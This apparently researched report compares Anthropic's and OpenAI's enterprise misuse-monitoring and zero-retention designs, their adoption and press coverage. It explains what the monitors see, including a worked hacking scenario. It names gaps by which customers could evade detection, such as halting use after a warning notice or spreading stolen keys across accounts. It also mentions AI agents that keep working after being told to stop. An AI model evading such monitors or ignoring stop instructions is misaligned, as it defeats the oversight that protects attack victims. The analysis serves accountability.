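In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. The documentation now includes a similar setting, "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off". Under it, OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs, which its staff may not review unless the law requires it. OpenAI doesn't specify in the description who holds the keys. It also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after notifying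 them in writing, and to store their text this way even if they didn't choose the setting. Anthropic's June rule made a similar change for all zero-retention customers at once.

OpenAI's software can still read text encrypted with a customer-controlled key. Under OpenAI's instructions for a separate feature, Enterprise Key Management, the customer gives OpenAI limited permission to use the key, as Anthropic's customers do with theirs. The article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that, at both companies, a promise that employees can't see the text is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't see it.

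The software looks for people who repeatedly test the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also looks for AI agents that keep working after someone has told them to stop. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios and other reporters the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

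When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. According to a diagram in OpenAI's August announcement, OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, with no customer content. OpenAI must also know which account the alert concerns, since it uses this information to decide whether to act against the customer. The announcement doesn't list the categories or explain what makes an alert severe.

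As with EFS, some features send data outside this path. OpenAI's batch, file-storage and agent services aren't eligible for zero retention and may store data even when a customer has turned it on.

### From preview to product

OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper the same month. Its documentation cites the paper's Appendix A for details of Private Retention. By late November, the documentation listed PSP among OpenAI's data controls and no longer called it a preview. Customers still need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and those who add PSP must meet further technical requirements. The August design did not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

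It is less clear whether any customer has to use PSP. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its framework for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI offers zero retention on it to eligible customers who get approval. The general documentation lists plain zero retention and zero retention with PSP as separate settings, and it names no model that requires PSP. If a customer can run Astra with plain zero retention, OpenAI has the same gap that Anthropic accepted under its exemption, though Anthropic describes its own gap as temporary.

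### One attack under both designs

Suppose the bank's programmer uses an AI model to break into a retailer. On Monday she asks about flaws in the software behind the retailer's online shop. On Wednesday she asks how to keep remote access to a server and which security tools would notice. Each question passes the real-time checks, but that night the monitoring software connects them and raises an alert. This example assumes that both companies' software is equally good, so that the comparison is only about who learns what.

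| Stage | The bank, under either design | Anthropic, under EFS | OpenAI, under PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks her questions | Has the text, but nobody has read it | Its real-time checks found nothing | Its real-time checks found nothing |
| The software raises an alert | Has the alert and can open the conversations | Possibly nothing | The alert's category and severity |
| The bank investigates | Learns who she is and whom she attacked | Only what the bank reports | Only what the bank shares, beyond the signal |
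| The bank dismisses her and stays silent | Knows the whole story | Possibly nothing | There was an alert, and perhaps no more followed |

OpenAI could act on Wednesday night, before anyone at the bank opened the alert. But it wouldn't know whether the requests came from the programmer, a thief with her key or a runaway agent, or whether the retailer had hired the bank to test its defenses. It also wouldn't know that the target was a retailer, so only the bank could warn the victim, as under Anthropic's design.

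If OpenAI suspended the account over an approved test, the bank would want to appeal. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports that customers would need to share relevant information with OpenAI to appeal. The bank might need to share only the test contract and a few excerpts, but even an innocent customer might have to give up some of the confidentiality it adopted PSP to protect. A guilty customer could avoid sharing anything by declining to appeal and moving to another model.

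The signal is most useful when the bank's managers ordered the attack, which is the case EFS handles worst. Under PSP, OpenAI would get the category and severity regardless of what the managers wanted. To explain the attack, the managers would have to lie to OpenAI, perhaps by claiming that the retailer had approved a test. OpenAI could then ask for proof and suspend the account if they refused.

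### When OpenAI's staff can read the text

OpenAI says its staff don't get access to a PSP customer's text even when the software flags it, but there are exceptions. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its scanner flags and has people review them, even under zero retention. OpenAI may also have to access the logs it holds under Private Retention to meet other legal requirements. A customer can always choose to share text for an appeal or an investigation.

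The broadest exception is a setting called Safety Retention. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention on a model from a specific customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then store text that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that text. This could give OpenAI evidence where it would otherwise have only the category of a suspected violation. Under EFS, Anthropic can get such evidence only if it already holds the text or the customer provides it.

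But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first. If the managers ordered the attack, they would receive the notice and could stop using the model before OpenAI stored anything. The power should work better against a lone programmer, as long as nobody warns her. Even then, OpenAI would probably capture only what she wrote after the switch, and her questions from Monday and Wednesday would still be in the bank's storage.

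So OpenAI's staff are kept from reading a PSP customer's text only while the customer keeps that setting, and OpenAI can change it. Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged conversations leaves its customers with a similar uncertainty.

### What a category and a severity can support

A single signal is weak evidence. In the earlier invented example, a company with 20,000 accounts received about 22 alerts a month, and about 2 were real. A developer that suspended an account over every signal would mostly punish innocent people. The severity level would help only if the software rated real attacks as more severe than approved tests, but the two can look the same.

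Counts are more useful. One more attacker might raise the company's monthly total from 22 alerts to 23, which nobody would notice, but a campaign run by managers that added 15 alerts would raise it to 37. If alerts arrive independently, a company that averages 22 a month would have 37 or more in only about 0.2% of months. Among 100 such companies, chance alone would produce a total that high about once every five months, so the developer could ask for an explanation each time. It shouldn't suspend companies automatically, because a large approved security test could cause the same jump.

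The developer could also compare alerts across customers. If alerts in one category doubled at many banks in the same week, either attackers had found a new method or an update had made the software worse, and both would be worth investigating. A thief who used keys stolen from five companies would be harder to find. The five alerts might share a category, but so would many others, and the category alone wouldn't link them to one person. OpenAI might connect them through the account and usage data it holds separately. It lists coordination across accounts as a risk that PSP should address, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the software compares text from different customers.

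A category doesn't show whether the alert was real or describe a new way past the safeguards, so OpenAI would depend on customers' reports for both, as Anthropic does.

The signal does reveal something about the customer. A run of cybersecurity alerts could suggest that a bank was testing its defenses or dealing with a break-in it hadn't yet announced. OpenAI's list of alerts could also become evidence in a lawsuit. In *The New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts. OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never had their data. With PSP, OpenAI would have at least the alert categories. Neither company has addressed whether a court could also obtain the text in a customer's storage through a suit against the developer.

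OpenAI's signal discloses little compared with what zero-retention customers already accept. OpenAI describes it as similar to what its existing safety systems produce, and Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under zero retention. A customer that lets Anthropic record that one request looked like a cyberattack has little reason to object if Anthropic also records that a series of requests did. Anthropic could probably add a similar signal without losing many customers, and would then have some way to notice a company that was ignoring its alerts.

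### Whether customers can check what leaves

Customers have to trust that the software sends out only what the developer promised. Gogia told CBINEWS that the design was entirely feasible and that the difficulty was verifying it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, which was before OpenAI's white paper.

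Sai Deep Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds privacy infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues for technical guarantees that outsiders can audit. One is confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Another is remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running there. Together they could let a bank confirm that the monitoring software was the version an auditor had approved, and that OpenAI's engineers couldn't watch it work. The unsolved problems Tetali lists include appeals, incidents and software updates, which replace the program that the auditor approved.

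Researchers are also trying to analyze text without decrypting it. In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested SealCall, which lets an outside company check an AI agent's planned actions while they stay encrypted. On 1,252 test cases, encryption didn't change any of the decisions they measured. SealCall's average F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous actions it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 0.84. If those two shares were equal, it would miss about one dangerous action in six. Checking an agent's planned actions is also a much smaller task than searching weeks of a bank's conversations.

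### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft has a simpler arrangement for customers who use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In a 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft warns customers whose abuse monitoring runs without human review that detection may be less accurate as a result. It notifies these customers of possible abuse and tells them to be ready to respond to avoid a service interruption. Microsoft therefore knows about the alert and expects a response, which Anthropic has not publicly required of EFS customers.

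Google's standard monitoring of advanced models, under which its employees may read flagged prompts, gives the provider more information than PSP does.

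## Effects on enterprise adoption

EFS was meant to win over businesses that had avoided Fable because of the June rule. There is good evidence that large companies wanted something like it, but very little evidence yet of how many use it.

### Why the June rule put off regulated companies

Part of the difficulty was that outsiders might read confidential documents. A law firm that shows a client's privileged material to an outsider can lose the legal protection that keeps the material out of court. A bank working on a merger has to control who knows about it, and EU rules require companies to list the people who have access to inside information. A drug company's safety reports can contain patients' medical details. Under the June rule, an automated flag could expose any of this information to a reviewer the customer had neither chosen nor cleared.

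Adding a company that stores sensitive data also takes work, even when the law allows it. Suppose a payroll company handles personal data for 500 employers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it needs its clients' authorization before another company processes that data on its behalf. Even if the authorization is general, it must still tell clients about each addition so they can object. To process payroll records with just one new model, Fable, it might have to notify 500 clients, amend contracts and answer objections.

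The change was greatest for Amazon Bedrock customers, many of whom had chosen Bedrock because model developers never saw their data. At the June launch, AWS told customers they had to opt into data sharing before using Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that this setting sent prompts and responses to Anthropic. A regulated company therefore had to amend its data-processing agreements, update its list of vendors and reconsider its legal basis for each use. Amazon now keeps retained Fable conversations in its own environment instead.

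US health-privacy law requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles patient data on its behalf, and a hospital's contract with Amazon doesn't cover Anthropic. InfoQ quotes a commenter who asked whether Anthropic would offer such a contract through Bedrock.

The setting's rollout made security teams more cautious. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, complained that it went live without notice, at the same time as the models. AWS let companies block it across their whole organization but explained how only in a subsection of its documentation. Changes to the setting also appeared under a different source in Amazon's activity log, so a tool watching only the usual Bedrock source would have missed them. A developer with the right permissions could have started sending company data to Anthropic before the security team knew this was possible.

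Microsoft is the clearest named example of a company that restricted Fable 5. According to TokenKarma, citing The Verge, Microsoft left the model out of those its employees could choose in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Other Claude models remained available because they operated under zero retention. Microsoft also turned Fable off by default for its Microsoft 365 customers. Willing reported in June that Microsoft's lawyers were still reviewing the rule. These reports cover the first days after the launch, so they don't show whether the restriction continued once Fable returned in July.

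The evidence about banks, hospitals and law firms is less specific. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) says such firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That overstates the law, since the GDPR allows a vendor to store personal data for 30 days if there is a legal basis and a suitable contract. For many companies, the obstacle was probably the cost and delay of getting approval. Some did see the retention rule as ruling out the models. A German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called it "a deal breaker", although the comment came from Reddit and doesn't name the company.

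### How customers shaped the design

Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers in industries including finance, health care, law, manufacturing and the public sector. They included a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, and all the US global systemically important banks, whose failure regulators think could damage the world's financial system. Anthropic also names companies including Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa.

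Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk spent months helping to define the terms for banks, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic doesn't identify them, but they may be the US global systemically important banks, which have also numbered eight in recent years.

Customers' objections to outside reviewers and to another data vendor led directly to the two main features of EFS, customer review and customer-owned storage.

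Anthropic was less convincing on customers' third concern, whether its automated monitoring would meet their regulators' standards. It replied that customers control how the data gets reviewed. But a bank examiner could still ask how many attacks the software misses, and the bank can't find that out by reviewing the alerts it receives.

Help Net Security describes the participants as "a self-selected group of large buyers". They wanted Fable enough to spend staff time on the design. Companies that object to any stored copy, or that are too small to get a meeting with Anthropic, are probably underrepresented. Anthropic also published the endorsements in its own announcement, where it was unlikely to quote a dissatisfied customer.

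Anthropic mentions only customers and cloud companies as participants. Neither had a strong reason to speak for outsiders whom a customer's employee might attack. This may help explain why the design sets out in detail who can read a bank's data but is vague about when the bank must tell anyone what it found.

### The commercial pressure

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, predicted that lost revenue would force Anthropic to change the June rule. The technology analyst Larry Dignan also criticized the rule. Anthropic was exposed to this kind of pressure because it was preparing to go public and relied on business customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, citing CNBC, reports that most of its revenue comes from businesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, previewed EFS on CNBC the week before the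 announcement and said it would help keep Salesforce customers' data private.

A company that refused Fable could keep using Anthropic's Opus models with zero retention, in which case Anthropic would lose only the additional money the company would have spent on Fable. Anthropic would lose much more if the company moved to a competitor, and OpenAI made that easier in August by offering zero retention on its own most capable models. *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) described the offer as aimed at organizations with sensitive material such as health data and financial records.

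Competition probably explains the timing of Anthropic's announcement better than it explains the design. The public offering may also have affected the timing, since Anthropic went public on November 19 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026) and Abdullahi dates the beta to November 23. But Anthropic had already said in September that it would begin the rollout in the fall, so the closeness of the dates is weak evidence of a connection.

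Willing sees the change as a sign that business customers are starting to influence how AI developers design their safeguards. That seems right, though their influence is limited. Customers won control over where the conversations are stored and who reads them, but Anthropic still holds that someone must store them. The temporary exemption is the larger concession because, while it lasts, no one has to store them.

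### What EFS costs a customer

A customer's main costs are setting the system up, paying people to investigate alerts, and its cloud bill, which is probably the smallest of the three. The table covers a hypothetical company whose 20,000 accounts produce 1,000 gigabytes of stored conversations a month. It uses typical cloud prices of 2.3 cents per gigabyte for a month's storage and 9 cents per gigabyte for moving data out of the provider's network. The investigation cost is based on the 159 staff hours from the earlier invented example, at an assumed $100 an hour.

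| Item | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Storing the conversations | $23 |
| Moving each conversation out once for analysis | $90 |
| Moving all 1,000 gigabytes out every day for 30 days | $2,700 |
| Investigating alerts | $15,900 |

The transfer cost depends on how often the software rereads the stored text and whether it runs outside the cloud provider's network. On Bedrock, where everything stays with Amazon, there may be no charge for moving data out. Even $2,700 would be minor for this company. A thousand gigabytes is roughly 250 billion tokens, the fragments of text that developers use to price their models. At Fable's base price of $10 per million input tokens, the company would pay $2.5 million to send that much text, though discounts for text Claude has already processed could reduce the bill considerably.

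Setting up EFS can be a bigger obstacle than the cloud bill. A company has to create the storage, connect the alerts to its security software, and check which features its applications use. According to Anthropic's documentation, EFS doesn't cover Agent Skills (reusable instructions and files for particular tasks) or the MCP connector (which links Claude to outside tools and data). If a company's AI agents depend on one of these features, it has to rebuild them or leave some data outside EFS.

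Losing the batch service can raise the cost of using the model itself. When Anthropic introduced the service in 2024, it charged half the normal price for requests that could wait. If that discount still applies, an insurer that summarizes claims overnight would pay about twice as much per claim after switching to ordinary requests.

Some companies may object to EFS regardless of price. Before Anthropic announced the details, Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that customer storage moves the mandatory copy but doesn't remove it. An opponent in a lawsuit could demand that copy, and an intruder could steal it. Banks already keep many business communications for years because regulators require it, so another archive may trouble them less. The objection is stronger for a law firm whose clients forbid extra copies.

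European companies may also worry about US legal requests. Farris had warned that the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad, would apply to conversations held by Anthropic. EFS moves the conversations to the customer's account, but the storage services available in the beta belong to Amazon and Google, also American companies.

### Companies without a security team

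A small company with 200 accounts and the same false-alarm rate as in the larger example would get about one false alert every five months. At four hours each, these alerts would take less than an hour of work a month on average.

A company that receives two or three alerts a year would find it hard to be ready for them. Hiring a security analyst for so few would make little sense, but someone still has to know where the conversations are stored, recognize exploit code and have the authority to cancel a key, perhaps after months without practice. If the only technical employee is on vacation, a real attack could continue until she returns.

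The standard 30-day rule may be the better choice for a small company with no special confidentiality duties, because Anthropic supplies the reviewers. A small law firm may be unable to let Anthropic's staff read its files or to investigate alerts itself. It could pay an outside security company bound by a confidentiality agreement to investigate them, use Claude through a legal product whose maker handles the alerts, or stay with an Opus model under zero retention. Each option avoids hiring an analyst, but the first two let another company see confidential text, and the third means giving up Fable.

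A company that refuses EFS may still have its data sent to Fable by a supplier. Forrester warned in June that any supplier could start using a Mythos-class model overnight. A law firm that rejected Fable for its own staff would still need to ask which models its document-search and transcription services use.

### Uptake since the beta opened

Anthropic has not published how many organizations have applied for EFS, been approved or finished setting it up, or how much Fable traffic passes through it. The public evidence is mainly about named companies at different stages of adoption.

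| Company | What is publicly known | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Helped shape the design and endorsed it in September | Demand and an intention to use it |
| FIS | Described how EFS would fit its existing work with Anthropic | An intention to use it |
| Stripe | Endorsed the design and joined the private beta | A trial |
| Salesforce | Took part in the consultation and the private beta | A trial |
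| Bridgewater | Joined the private beta | A trial |
| Cisco | Endorsed EFS when the public beta opened | Demand |
| Microsoft | Restricted its employees' use of Fable in June | Resistance to the June rule |

Several of the September endorsements described benefits that most customers did not yet have. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said EFS "gives us exactly what we asked for" almost three months before the public beta opened. Stripe was more careful, saying EFS "will enable" it to use the models. In November, Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, told Pogorelec that the balance EFS strikes was critical to wider adoption at organizations like his, but he didn't say that Cisco had deployed it.

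Trials are better evidence of adoption than endorsements because a company has to connect real systems and assign staff to run one. But a trial can involve only one team for a few weeks. To show adoption, Bridgewater or Stripe would need to report something like the share of its Claude traffic under EFS or the number of employees who use Fable through it.

No regulator appears to have publicly approved or objected to the design. A regulator's view could matter more to a bank than another bank's endorsement, because an examiner who considered the monitoring inadequate could make the bank change its plans after it had paid for the setup. The involvement of every US systemically important bank suggests that their security chiefs expect EFS to satisfy examiners, but only an examination would test that.

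When Anthropic publishes customer numbers for EFS, they may not reflect demand. Anthropic decides who is eligible, which could keep the numbers low even if many customers want EFS. On Bedrock, AWS's year-end deadline for plain zero retention could raise them by giving eligible customers a reason to switch whether or not they like EFS. Anthropic also requires EFS for Bedrock customers who want the wider access it gives approved security teams.

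### Why a before-and-after comparison could mislead

Comparing Fable's use before and after September 1, when eligible customers first got zero retention, would give a distorted measure of the June rule's effect. Because of the export-control suspension in June, Fable was available for only about 65 of the 84 days from June 9 through August 31, but for all 83 days from September 1 until the day before the beta opened. A company that used Fable equally on every available day would therefore show about 28% more total use in the second period.

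Starting the comparison in July excludes the missing days but not the suspension's other effects. Some companies may have delayed projects because they feared another shutdown. Ashish Nagar, chief executive of the customer-service company LevelAI, told Willing in June that businesses shouldn't depend on a public AI provider for anything critical, because access could end at any time. A company that took his advice might have avoided Fable all summer for reasons unrelated to data retention.

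Anthropic made several other changes on September 1, any of which could have attracted customers who had no objection to the 30-day rule. According to Axios, Anthropic cut by 75% the price of reusing text that Claude had already processed. Fable 5.1 was also a stronger model, and its safeguards interrupted medical and biology questions 85% less often.

Anthropic could better estimate the effect of zero retention by comparing two groups of customers over the same period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of companies using Fable rose from 10% to 40% among those offered zero retention in September, and from 50% to 60% among those that had accepted the 30-day rule all along. Both groups got the new model and the lower price, so those changes might account for 10 points of the first group's 30-point rise, and zero retention for the other 20. This assumes that usage would have risen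 by the same amount in both groups without the offer, which is uncertain because Anthropic chose who received it.

Even that estimate would measure demand for zero retention without the requirements of EFS, because exempted customers had no storage to set up and no Safety Cases to investigate from September to late November. They could now move to EFS without using Fable more, so overall usage could stay flat while EFS spread quickly. Customers don't show whether they will accept the requirements until the exemption ends and they have to choose between EFS, the 30-day rule and a different model.

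## How the press and security commentators judged the move

Press verdicts on EFS also depended on the comparison each writer made. On November 23, Engadget's headline on Bonifacic's article accurately said that Anthropic "softens" its data retention policy. A day later, SecurityWeek's headline on Kovacs' article said, also accurately, that Anthropic "expands" its safeguards for detecting misuse.

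### Whether Anthropic retreated

If a bank using Fable under the 30-day rule switched to EFS on the day the beta opened, the switch moved both its conversations and their review from Anthropic to the bank. For that bank, Anthropic has softened its policy.

The second bank had been using Fable with plain zero retention, under the temporary exemption. After the switch, it has to store every conversation, let software search them, and investigate the alerts. Anthropic has therefore expanded monitoring for this bank. SecurityWeek's summary fits this comparison, since it presents EFS as a tool for zero-retention customers.

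Most of the September coverage compared EFS with the June rule and so described it as a retreat. PYMNTS wrote that Anthropic was revising its policy after "customer pushback", and Willing called the change a reversal. The headline on Willing's article even said that Anthropic "drops" the retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1. That was true only for customers with the temporary exemption, which covers Fable but not Mythos. The Stack reported more precisely that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

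PYMNTS also reported that the June rule would continue for non-enterprise subscribers. The rule remained the default for any business without EFS or the exemption, but a manager at a mid-sized company could have concluded from this report that it no longer applied to businesses.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the June policy "a big unforced error" because OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero retention. However, Anthropic appears to have expected the reaction. In a June statement that Popular AI quotes, it said the requirement "carries real costs" with customers but helped it study and counter jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

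According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article in The Batch, the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic repeated in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt something similar. Anthropic therefore seems to have accepted that risk knowingly. A better argument for calling the rule an error is that Anthropic gave selected customers plain zero retention in September and has not explained why it couldn't have done so in June.

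EFS is meant to replace that exemption. An exempted customer that read only Engadget's headline in November might have expected looser terms, but its next step was to accept more storage and monitoring.

### Whether "zero data retention" is a fair name

Willing quoted Anthropic's statement at the launch of Fable 5.1 that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". Popular AI had already rejected that comparison in August, when only the plan's outline was known, calling the plan "custody, not ZDR". Box's Aaron Levie had predicted that developers would end up offering something that "kind of technically resembles ZDR".

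The name "zero retention" is literally accurate, because Anthropic uses it only for what Anthropic itself stores. Customers could always keep their own logs under plain zero retention, but EFS requires them to keep a copy and let the provider's software read it. TechRadar's headline, *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, avoided the ambiguity by naming the company that would not keep the data.

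Anthropic's wording varies. Its technical documentation calls the new arrangement "EFS ZDR". Its help page about Covered Models refers to "retained monitoring data" and presents plain ZDR as a temporary option before customers move to EFS, which implies that ZDR and EFS are different things.

Willing advised buyers to find out exactly what "zero retention" covers, including logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts. For customers who buy directly from Anthropic, the published terms give these answers:

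| Type of data | Plain zero retention | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and responses | Nobody has to keep them | The customer has to keep them |
| Prompts and responses that Anthropic's systems flag | Anthropic may keep them for up to two years | The same, if the terms mean what they say |
| Results of the safety classifiers | Anthropic keeps them | Probably the same |
| Templates for structured outputs | Anthropic keeps them for up to 24 hours after their last use | The same, unless the customer's encryption key has turned the feature off |

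So "zero" was never exact, even under the older arrangement. But the first row covers nearly all of a customer's confidential text, and the two arrangements differ most there.

The Batch raised a harder objection, that hiding text from a company's employees does not hide it from the company's systems, which still have to read it. The article quotes Anthropic's Sholto Douglas, who described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you".

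Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the article directly. Its closest answer is its account of the November beta, reported by Pogorelec. In the beta, only automated monitoring systems have access on the provider's side, and review by employees is ruled out. Anthropic thus concedes The Batch's factual point that software can read the text, and the remaining disagreement is about how much that matters.

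The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 in June because the retention rule would have exposed its private questions. Even under zero retention, Anthropic's systems process the questions, because Claude has to read them to answer and the classifiers check them too, but the foundation could avoid leaving a copy with Anthropic. EFS would let the foundation hold the copy itself, although the two-year exception for flagged text might still worry it.

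The Batch's objection applies more strongly to what happens after Claude has answered. An intruder who took control of Anthropic's systems under plain zero retention could read new requests as they arrived but would find no archive of old ones. Under EFS, an intruder who controlled the monitoring software might be able to read the recent conversations of every customer it served. The intrusion might show up in the customers' logs, and each customer could cut off access, but only after someone noticed it.

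Anthropic also decides what the software looks for. The Batch pointed out in September that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed the specific criteria for calling something a cyberattack or unsafe. If Anthropic changed the software to flag conversations that mentioned a rival's models, and received even a count of the alerts, it could learn which customers were considering a competitor without any employee reading the conversations. There is no sign that Anthropic has done anything like this, and it promised in June to use retained text only for safety, but customers have no published way to check the software against that promise.

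The Batch prefers the strictest of the four levels of cloud privacy it described in 2024, at which the provider cannot access the data at all. Its objection is a reason for a company with extremely sensitive text to run a model on its own machines, which it can't do with Claude. It isn't a reason to prefer the old arrangement, because plain zero retention doesn't meet that standard either.

The article also says that the large cloud companies, unlike the AI developers, can be expected not to look at customers' data without a warrant or similar legal process. It discloses that Ng sits on Amazon's board. The contrast is weak for Claude, because Amazon operates the EFS monitoring on Bedrock, and Google's standard monitoring lets Google employees read flagged prompts.

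"Zero data retention" fairly describes what Anthropic ordinarily stores, but not what happens to the conversations. A lawyer who tells a client that the firm uses Claude with zero retention could leave the client thinking no record exists, when the firm has a searchable archive. "Customer-held retention" would be a clearer name.

### Who noticed that the investigation had moved

Help Net Security explained the transfer most clearly in September, when it told security chiefs at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Customers had asked to do the reviewing themselves, which helps explain why Anthropic met little resistance.

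Other outlets mentioned the same fact but treated it mainly as a privacy benefit. TechRadar reported that flagged issues would go to the customer, keeping Anthropic's workers away from potentially sensitive data. Willing wrote that customers could decide who reviews flagged activity, an advantage where rules limit who may see the information. She also named "which organization is responsible for monitoring it" as one of the larger questions about corporate data, but she treated this as a question of control over the data and didn't ask what that organization would do with an alert.

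PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's staff would not need to review anything, but did not explain that the customer's staff would do it instead. Its report relied partly on CNBC's interview with Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, who said the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on the alternative. The Batch wrote of the developers' shared method, "No human review is required." A reader could take that to mean that software settles each case, but someone at the customer has to decide whether the misuse is real.

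The Stack opened its article with the continued monitoring and the customer's control over storage. It gave "hacking another company" as its example of misuse, the kind of case where the customer's interests differ most from the victim's. But the free part of the article did not discuss who would investigate.

Two September articles on security sites covered EFS together with Anthropic's response to incidents involving its own models. Security Arsenal's *Anthropic Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (2026) appeared on the same day as Kovacs's *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026) and used similar words, so it may not be an independent judgment. Anthropic described its response to the incidents in a separate post and presented EFS as an answer to customers who found the June rule difficult, although covering the two together could suggest that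 it built EFS because of the incidents.

Security Arsenal recognized that EFS changes the customer's role. Its article for security teams called EFS a "structural shift" in how AI vendors expect customers to think about data governance and detecting abuse. By November, the point had become routine. Pogorelec reported without comment that security teams would investigate what the software flagged, and gave more attention to how they could retrieve the alerts.

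### Insider misuse and the lack of independent voices

Few commentators examined insider misuse. Help Net Security's September article focused on stolen credentials, where the customer is usually a victim and wants to act. Pogorelec mentioned deliberate misuse but did not discuss who at the customer might commit it. These two articles and those by TechRadar, Willing, PYMNTS and The Batch did not consider what happens if the person misusing Claude also handles the alerts, or if the customer's managers approved the misuse.

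The choice of sources probably explains part of this. Reporters writing on the day of the announcement relied heavily on Anthropic's text, which mentions insider risk only as something that companies already monitor. The people they quoted about the design were mostly Anthropic's staff or customers that had helped shape it, such as Wells Fargo. Willing quoted an outsider, Scott Dawson, head of the payments company DECTA UK, but Dawson warned that AI would make fraud faster and more convincing and didn't assess EFS.

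The most pointed independent comments came before Anthropic's move and concerned other arrangements. In June, Chris Farris criticized Amazon's data-sharing setting, and Geoffrey Mattson asked how anyone could tell who was responsible for an AI agent's actions. In August, before Anthropic published its own alternative, Sanchit Vir Gogia compared OpenAI's design with the June rule. The forum users quoted by InfoQ and Popular AI wanted to know whether their employers would approve Fable, and one said a legal team had refused because zero retention was unavailable.

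Forrester came closest to addressing accountability in June, although it was writing about Fable's real-time safeguards. It objected that Anthropic alone decided what counted as acceptable risk for companies around the world, "without any real public governance structure". EFS gives customers a say in judging alerts, but Anthropic still decides what triggers them.
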